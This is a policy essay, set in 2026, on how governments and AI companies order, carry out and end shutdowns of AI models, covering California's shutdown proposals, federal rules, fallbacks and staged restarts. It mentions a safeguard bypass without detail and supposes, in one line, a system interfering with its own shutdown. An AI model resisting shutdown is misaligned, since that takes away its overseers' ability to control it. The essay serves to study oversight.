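In August, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have swapped roles, but the difference between them was smaller than it looked. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's statement that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. Both companies were preparing to go public. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.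 Some of that pause probably overlapped with the public argument about who was slowing down.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on a limit to capability until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggested is how well a model predicts text, but Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that each laboratory uses different data and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its score.

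Anthropic's November delay shows how much discretion a company keeps when it acts alone. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time, and Anthropic itself will judge in January whether it has made enough progress to restart. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following.

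Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, although he recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the gap to pressure from investors to release new models as quickly as possible. This is UNN's interpretation, but it is plausible because Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. Amodei says the wait may get longer.

### When customers are attached to the system

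Halting a consumer product can also take away something users are attached to, a loss that the halts of 2026 mostly avoided. In February 2023, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika removed erotic role play. The app still worked, but many users felt that the companion they knew was gone. The company restored the feature for existing users the following month.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, by De Freitas and co-authors, studied the episode and found that users who thought their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. People who post about a change online are probably more upset than the average user, so their posts can't show how common the grief was. But the researchers' experiments also supported the finding about identity change.

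OpenAI faced a milder version of this reaction in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from the ChatGPT menu. Some users who had grown fond of GPT-4o's warmer manner protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

Both cases are relevant to temporary shutdowns, although neither company was carrying one out. A fallback can outperform the original on every test and still feel like a loss to someone attached to the original. The quick reversals also show how hard customers can push a company to restart a system. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days because it had removed the model for commercial reasons. If it had removed the model because of a dangerous fault, the same users would probably have protested just as loudly, and managers would have had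 to refuse them until the repair was ready.

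## Rules for ordering and ending a shutdown

Managers and officials could more easily resist pressure to restart early if the conditions for restarting were written down before the halt. Nobody had done this for Fable 5. Since then, the Atlantic Council and Maldonado have each proposed federal rules meant to make the next shutdown order go better. California had begun work on shutdown rules two years earlier.

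### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that year, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". When using that capability, the developer would have had to consider the risk that a shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure".

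The infrastructure clause was unusual because it treated the shutdown itself as a possible source of harm. But it required the developer to weigh risks that the developer mostly couldn't see. If a water utility used the model through a contractor's software, for example, the developer would see only the contractor's account. The developer also had to consider the risk only "as appropriate", so it could arguably comply by considering the utility briefly before cutting it off. And the bill defined critical infrastructure by effects "in the state", which left out a hospital in Oregon that would lose the same model.

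The bill limited a full shutdown to models and copies the developer controlled, so it did not cover downloaded copies. The developer would largely have decided when to shut down, but would have had to describe the conditions for doing so in advance.

The state then tried a weaker approach. A California State Assembly analysis of a 2025 draft of SB 53, a later AI safety bill, describes the draft's shutdown provision as "a disclosure requirement only". *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom returned to the stronger idea in September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents. His executive order asked experts to consider a shutoff but didn't require one, according to *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026).

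### The November 2026 report

Newsom released the resulting recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would let state officials halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of escaping human control. The developer would have the first chance to act, and the state would step in only if the developer "cannot or will not" contain the danger, as Saxena puts it in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

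That is a high threshold. According to CalMatters, state law currently defines a catastrophic risk as a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or property damage. If the new power uses this definition, it won't cover a model that puts wrong doses in discharge letters and harms 20 patients. It might not have covered Fable 5 either. Officials would have had to show that a variant of the bypass could do damage on that scale, and that Anthropic wouldn't fix it, which is disputed.

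#### Obeying first and going to court afterwards

An order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction. This rule is meant to stop a company from keeping its system running in the hope that a judge will block the order.

However, an unlawful order can do most of its damage before a judge reviews it. Civilian agencies went 27 days without Claude before Judge Lin suspended the federal ban. A statute could reduce this damage by requiring officials to present their evidence at a hearing within three days, with the shutdown staying in force until then. A mistaken order would then cause three days of disruption and a backlog. The judge might still defer to officials on a technical question that nobody has had time to examine, so an early hearing would catch orders with no evidence more reliably than orders with weak evidence.

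#### The least restrictive means

The report would require officials to use the least restrictive measures that remove the threat, according to UA.News. This should prevent a worldwide shutdown when blocking one feature would be enough. But a narrow order helps only if the provider can carry it out by the deadline, as the Fable 5 order showed.

Officials therefore need to know in advance what a provider can switch off separately. The report partly meets this need. It describes several layers of intervention instead of a single switch, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Developers would prepare containment protocols with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, with a full stop as the last resort, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء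 الاصطناعي من الشركات* explains. An official with these protocols could order a provider to disable agents but leave chat running, knowing that the provider had already tested this.

#### Ending the order

The state would have to lift an order once the imminent danger had passed, which addresses the open-ended wording of the June letter. The rule works well for an attack in progress, which has a recognisable end. It works less well for a flaw in a model's safeguards, because that danger lasts until somebody repairs the flaw, and people can disagree about whether a repair is good enough. Officials negotiating over Fable 5 reportedly began by asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass. They could make the same demand under this rule by arguing that the danger hasn't passed while any bypass remains.

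After each order, the California Office of Emergency Services would investigate, draw lessons and update its guidance. If the office also gave the order, it would be judging its own decision. An outside reviewer would be safer, and publishing the findings would also help.

#### Models on other people's servers

Al Bayan reports that the California document acknowledges the difficulty of disabling models already running on independent outside servers. A developer wanting to escape shutdown orders could therefore publish its model's weights, which would make any later emergency harder to contain. To avoid rewarding this, the state would have to examine models before their weights are released, as Maldonado recommends.

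#### Where the legislation stands

Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, and he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. He said that leaving it to his successor would mean action "five, six months later" (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

In a smaller, more recent step, Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws that don't exist yet, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). He said four lawmakers, whom he didn't name, had drafted bills based on the report. The two related bills the article describes concern the pace of AI development and safety standards, so it is unclear which bill would include the shutdown power. A new legislature takes office on 7 December,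 and any special session will probably be up to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

Some critics think the report is too cautious. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, the website of a grassroots campaign, objects that the state would cap automated AI research only once it created a material risk of catastrophe, which may be too late. The objection also applies to shutdown orders, though the campaign doesn't make that argument. If a danger is already imminent, officials may have only hours to act, and they would have to spend some of them establishing that the developer can't or won't contain it.

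Anthropic's reported reaction was encouraging about independent evaluation and didn't address the shutdown power.

### Proposals for federal orders

#### Written findings and expiry dates

The Atlantic Council wants the Commerce Department to publish its criteria for restricting a deployed model. The criteria would cover which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Under the executive order of 2 June, a classified process sets the threshold for which models the government reviews, so a company can't tell in advance whether its model will be reviewed. But public criteria could show attackers and careless developers how to stay just below the threshold. The Atlantic Council accepts that some technical details may have to remain secret, which seems a fair compromise if the categories of harm are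 public.

The Atlantic Council also proposes separating testing from enforcement. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would examine the model, and the export-control bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding. But the Council itself describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director, so an urgent order might be delayed because CAISI has too few staff to write the finding.

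A bigger problem is that the proposed wording of that finding would require "broad, ongoing harm" before the government could suspend public access to a model. Read literally, this would forbid an order until people were already being hurt. If a bypass could help someone attack a power grid but hadn't caused any harm yet, the government couldn't order a suspension to prevent the attack, which is the purpose of such an order. Changing the wording to "broad harm, under way or likely soon" would keep most of the restraint on the government while letting it act before the harm begins.

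The finding would go to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. The committees couldn't veto the order, so an administration determined to misuse the power still could. The deadline may be useful mainly because officials would have to write down their reasons while they could still change their minds.

Emergency orders would then expire after thirty days unless the government renewed them with new evidence. Neither the controls on Fable 5 nor the civilian ban on Claude lasted that long, but the limit would still have affected negotiations. Both Anthropic and officials would have known in June that the company could wait out any demand unrelated to the bypass.

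#### Smaller steps before a full stop

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, proposes that the government start with the method software companies already use for security flaws. Officials would describe the bypass to the provider in confidence and give it a fixed period to repair its safeguards and verify the repair. They would escalate only if that failed, first by adding safeguards for the specific behaviour or limiting access to the most capable models. They would order a global stop only as a last resort, unless there was a credible risk of catastrophe.

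She cites the return of Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted institutions as evidence that narrower options existed. That option existed on 26 June, after officials had spent two weeks on the problem. It is less clear that it existed on the afternoon of 12 June, when nobody seems to have had a list of acceptable users. A government that wants to keep access open to some users on the first day of an emergency has to vet them beforehand.

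The flaw also remains in place during the repair period, so officials could set the period's length by how widely the flaw is known. They could allow two weeks if only the researchers who found it know about it, since the delay then matters little, and a few hours if the method is already circulating online.

Maldonado also proposes a standard severity rating for bypasses, modelled on the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It wouldn't have settled the dispute in June, because rating the bypass by what it had produced would have favoured Anthropic, while rating it by what a variant might produce would have favoured the government. The scale's designers must choose one basis or publish two scores.

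#### Whether Congress has acted

None of these federal rules appears to have become law. The June executive order required a voluntary framework by 1 August. Of these rules, only the published criteria could have come through that framework, and a later administration could withdraw them.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Congress still drafting AI legislation. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for a power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act, reportedly so that it would override only state AI laws less strict than its own rules. If Congress passed that version, a stricter shutdown power in California would probably survive. The Democrats who won both chambers in November seem keen to regulate AI, but their leaders haven't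 agreed which committees would do it.

### Preparing before an order arrives

Most of these rules assume that somebody can stop the system in an orderly way, which takes preparation. *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, is an early statement of this that adapted incident response from cybersecurity to AI models. It described measures that developers could take after release, from restricting particular users or uses to withdrawing the model. It also recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, maintain a team with response plans, and get customers to agree beforehand that the developer may take these measures. Customer agreement matters because a provider whose contracts promise uninterrupted service has a reason to hesitate when it should act fast.

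California's proposed containment protocols, a later version of the same idea, would add two requirements. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and independent bodies would have to test the procedure regularly. Such tests must also check that the system does not interfere with its own shutdown.

#### A register of where the system runs

A register would supply the information needed to apply the SB 1047 clause. For each site, it would need to record the model in use, the product it is built into, the fallback, how long a safe stop takes and whom to call at night. The provider could then see, for example, that a water utility using the model through a contractor's account needs four hours to switch to its fallback, while an advertising agency needs none.

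A complete national register would also help an attacker, since it would show which hospitals and utilities depend on which model. It would quickly go out of date because companies often change software. It is probably better for each operator to keep its own full record and give the provider only a contact and the time needed for a safe stop. Officials would lose their overview, but they could still reach the sites where an abrupt stop is dangerous.

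#### Rehearsing the fallback

Rehearsals keep staff in practice, but they reduce output, and it's easy to hold too many. In the earlier example, the hospital group finished 500 discharge letters a day with its AI model. Practised staff could finish 450 without it, and lack of practice meant 250 fewer letters over a ten-day halt. Each full-day rehearsal with practised staff therefore reduces output by 50 letters. Monthly rehearsals reduce it by 600 letters a year, which is worthwhile only if the group expects more than two such halts a year. Rehearsals every three months reduce it by 200 letters a year and break even at slightly less than one halt a year.

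The case for rehearsing is stronger because staff use the same skills in ordinary outages. The hospital can also choose when to rehearse, so it can pick a quiet Tuesday and postpone some letters, while a shutdown order may arrive on a Friday evening with patients waiting. The calculation's weakest assumption is that the benefit of practice lasts three months, which nobody has measured for this kind of work.

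#### A second supplier

Keeping a second model ready protects an operator against an order that names one provider, but much less against an order based on an ability that several models share. The backup can also fail if too many operators switch to it at once. Suppose one provider handles 60% of the market's work and its rival handles 40%, with spare capacity for another 10% of the market's work. If officials stop the first provider, the rival can absorb only a sixth of the displaced work. An operator that depends on the backup has to pay for reserved capacity, which costs more than opening an account.

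When users have a second supplier, they are more likely to switch to another model during a shutdown, but the switch is often less harmful. Hospital staff, for example, can send patients' notes to a model under contract instead of a free chatbot.

### Bringing the system back in stages

A staged restart restores the system to a small share of users first and expands access only if the system passes a test chosen in advance. This limits the damage if the repair doesn't work.

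How much it can reveal depends on how often the fault occurs. Suppose people use a model a million times a day, and the provider restores 1% of that use for a day, which gives 10,000 uses. If the fault would still appear once in every 5,000 uses, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.86,

or 86%. If it would appear once in a million uses, the chance is only 1%, although at full use it would appear about once a day. The test also needs someone to recognise the fault when it happens, which is harder for a subtly wrong dose than for a crash.

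Officials learn very little about deliberate misuse from a staged restart. When Mythos 5 returned to vetted institutions, a month without an attack would have shown that the institutions were trustworthy, not that the safeguards worked. For a flaw like the one in Fable 5, testers have to try to break the repair. They should keep some variants of their techniques secret from the provider, which could otherwise train the model to block only the techniques it knows about.

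It makes sense to restore service first to users who can tolerate errors. Hospitals may lose the most from a halt, but they are also the worst places to discover that a repair has failed, so some of the people with the greatest need will wait longest.

### Where the rules conflict

#### Notice

Advance notice gives users time to change over, but it leaves the danger in place while they do. In the earlier ambulance dispatch example, a real fault would do $50 million of harm a day and a stop costs $4 million a day. If officials think the fault is 20% likely, a day's notice adds $10 million of expected harm, far more than it is likely to save. If a real fault would do only $2 million of harm a day, the same notice adds $400,000 and may well be worth giving.

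A single statutory notice period would therefore be wrong for many orders. It is more promising to vary the notice by user, since a provider can separate accounts. It could cut off casual users immediately and give the water utility its four hours, if it has a register showing which accounts belong to which kind of user. This fails if the dangerous users can pose as utilities.

#### Evidence

According to UA.News, the California power would require "compelling evidence". If courts took this to mean that the threat must be more likely than not, officials who thought the ambulance fault 40% likely would have to leave the system running, even though the expected harm would be $20 million a day, five times the cost of stopping.

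A lower standard of proof would produce more false alarms. One way to reduce the conflict is to require stronger evidence the longer a shutdown lasts. Officials could order a stop of up to three days on reasonable suspicion but would need much stronger evidence to continue it. The rules would also have to bar them from issuing a new three-day order on the same suspicion, because otherwise they could keep extending the shutdown without stronger evidence.

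#### Compensation

Paying operators for an order that turns out to be mistaken gives them less reason to delay. Suppose the government repays a share c of K, the one-off cost of stopping, whenever it withdraws an order as unfounded. Waiting then saves the operator less, and the earlier condition for delay, in which w is the daily chance of withdrawal, becomes

b + w(1 − c)K > qf + h.

With the numbers used there, this becomes 0.2 + 0.3(1 − c) > 0.4, in millions of dollars. An operator that recovers more than a third of its costs is better off stopping immediately.

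But if the government also pays after justified orders, it insures providers against their own mistakes and gives them less reason to prevent them. Limiting payment to unfounded orders avoids most of this problem. Paying operators instead of providers also helps, since an operator such as a hospital didn't build the model. A hospital could still neglect its fallback if it expected full repayment, so the payment should be based on what the halt would have cost an operator with a working fallback.

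Compensation also affects officials' decisions. An agency that must pay for mistaken orders out of its own budget will be more careful about ordering shutdowns, and may hold back when one is needed. Paying from a general fund weakens both effects.

#### When an order expires before the test is finished

An expiry date can also conflict with a rule that a system must pass a test before it returns. Suppose an order shuts down the hospital group's model because the model sometimes gets doses wrong. The provider delivers a repair on day 20, and testing it will take until day 36. The order expires on day 30 unless officials produce new evidence. They have none, because the shutdown has prevented the model from making new mistakes.

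Suppose the repair has a 70% chance of working. If it fails, running the model everywhere does $2 million of harm a day, while keeping the model off costs users $0.3 million a day. The table compares the choices for the six days between the expiry and the end of the test. The last choice assumes that restarting at 10% of normal use supplies enough real letters to finish the test two days early, and that the shutdown continues if the repair fails.

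| Choice | Cost of lost use | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restart on expiry | $0 | $3.6 million | $3.6 million |
| Full stop until the test ends | $1.8 million | $0 | $1.8 million |
| Restart at 10% while testing | $1.26 million | $0.24 million | $1.5 million |

Letting the order expire costs twice as much as waiting for the test. But without an expiry date, officials might pursue some other demand and keep the model off for another 90 days, which would cost $27 million. If the chance of that is more than about 7%, even a rigid expiry date is better than none.

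An exception could avoid most of this loss. The statute could allow one extension, without new evidence, until the end of a test already under way. Officials would have to publish the test and its final date before the original thirty days ran out. The provider could restart in full on the test's final date unless the repair had failed. Officials could still choose an unnecessarily long test, so somebody outside the agency would need the power to shorten it.
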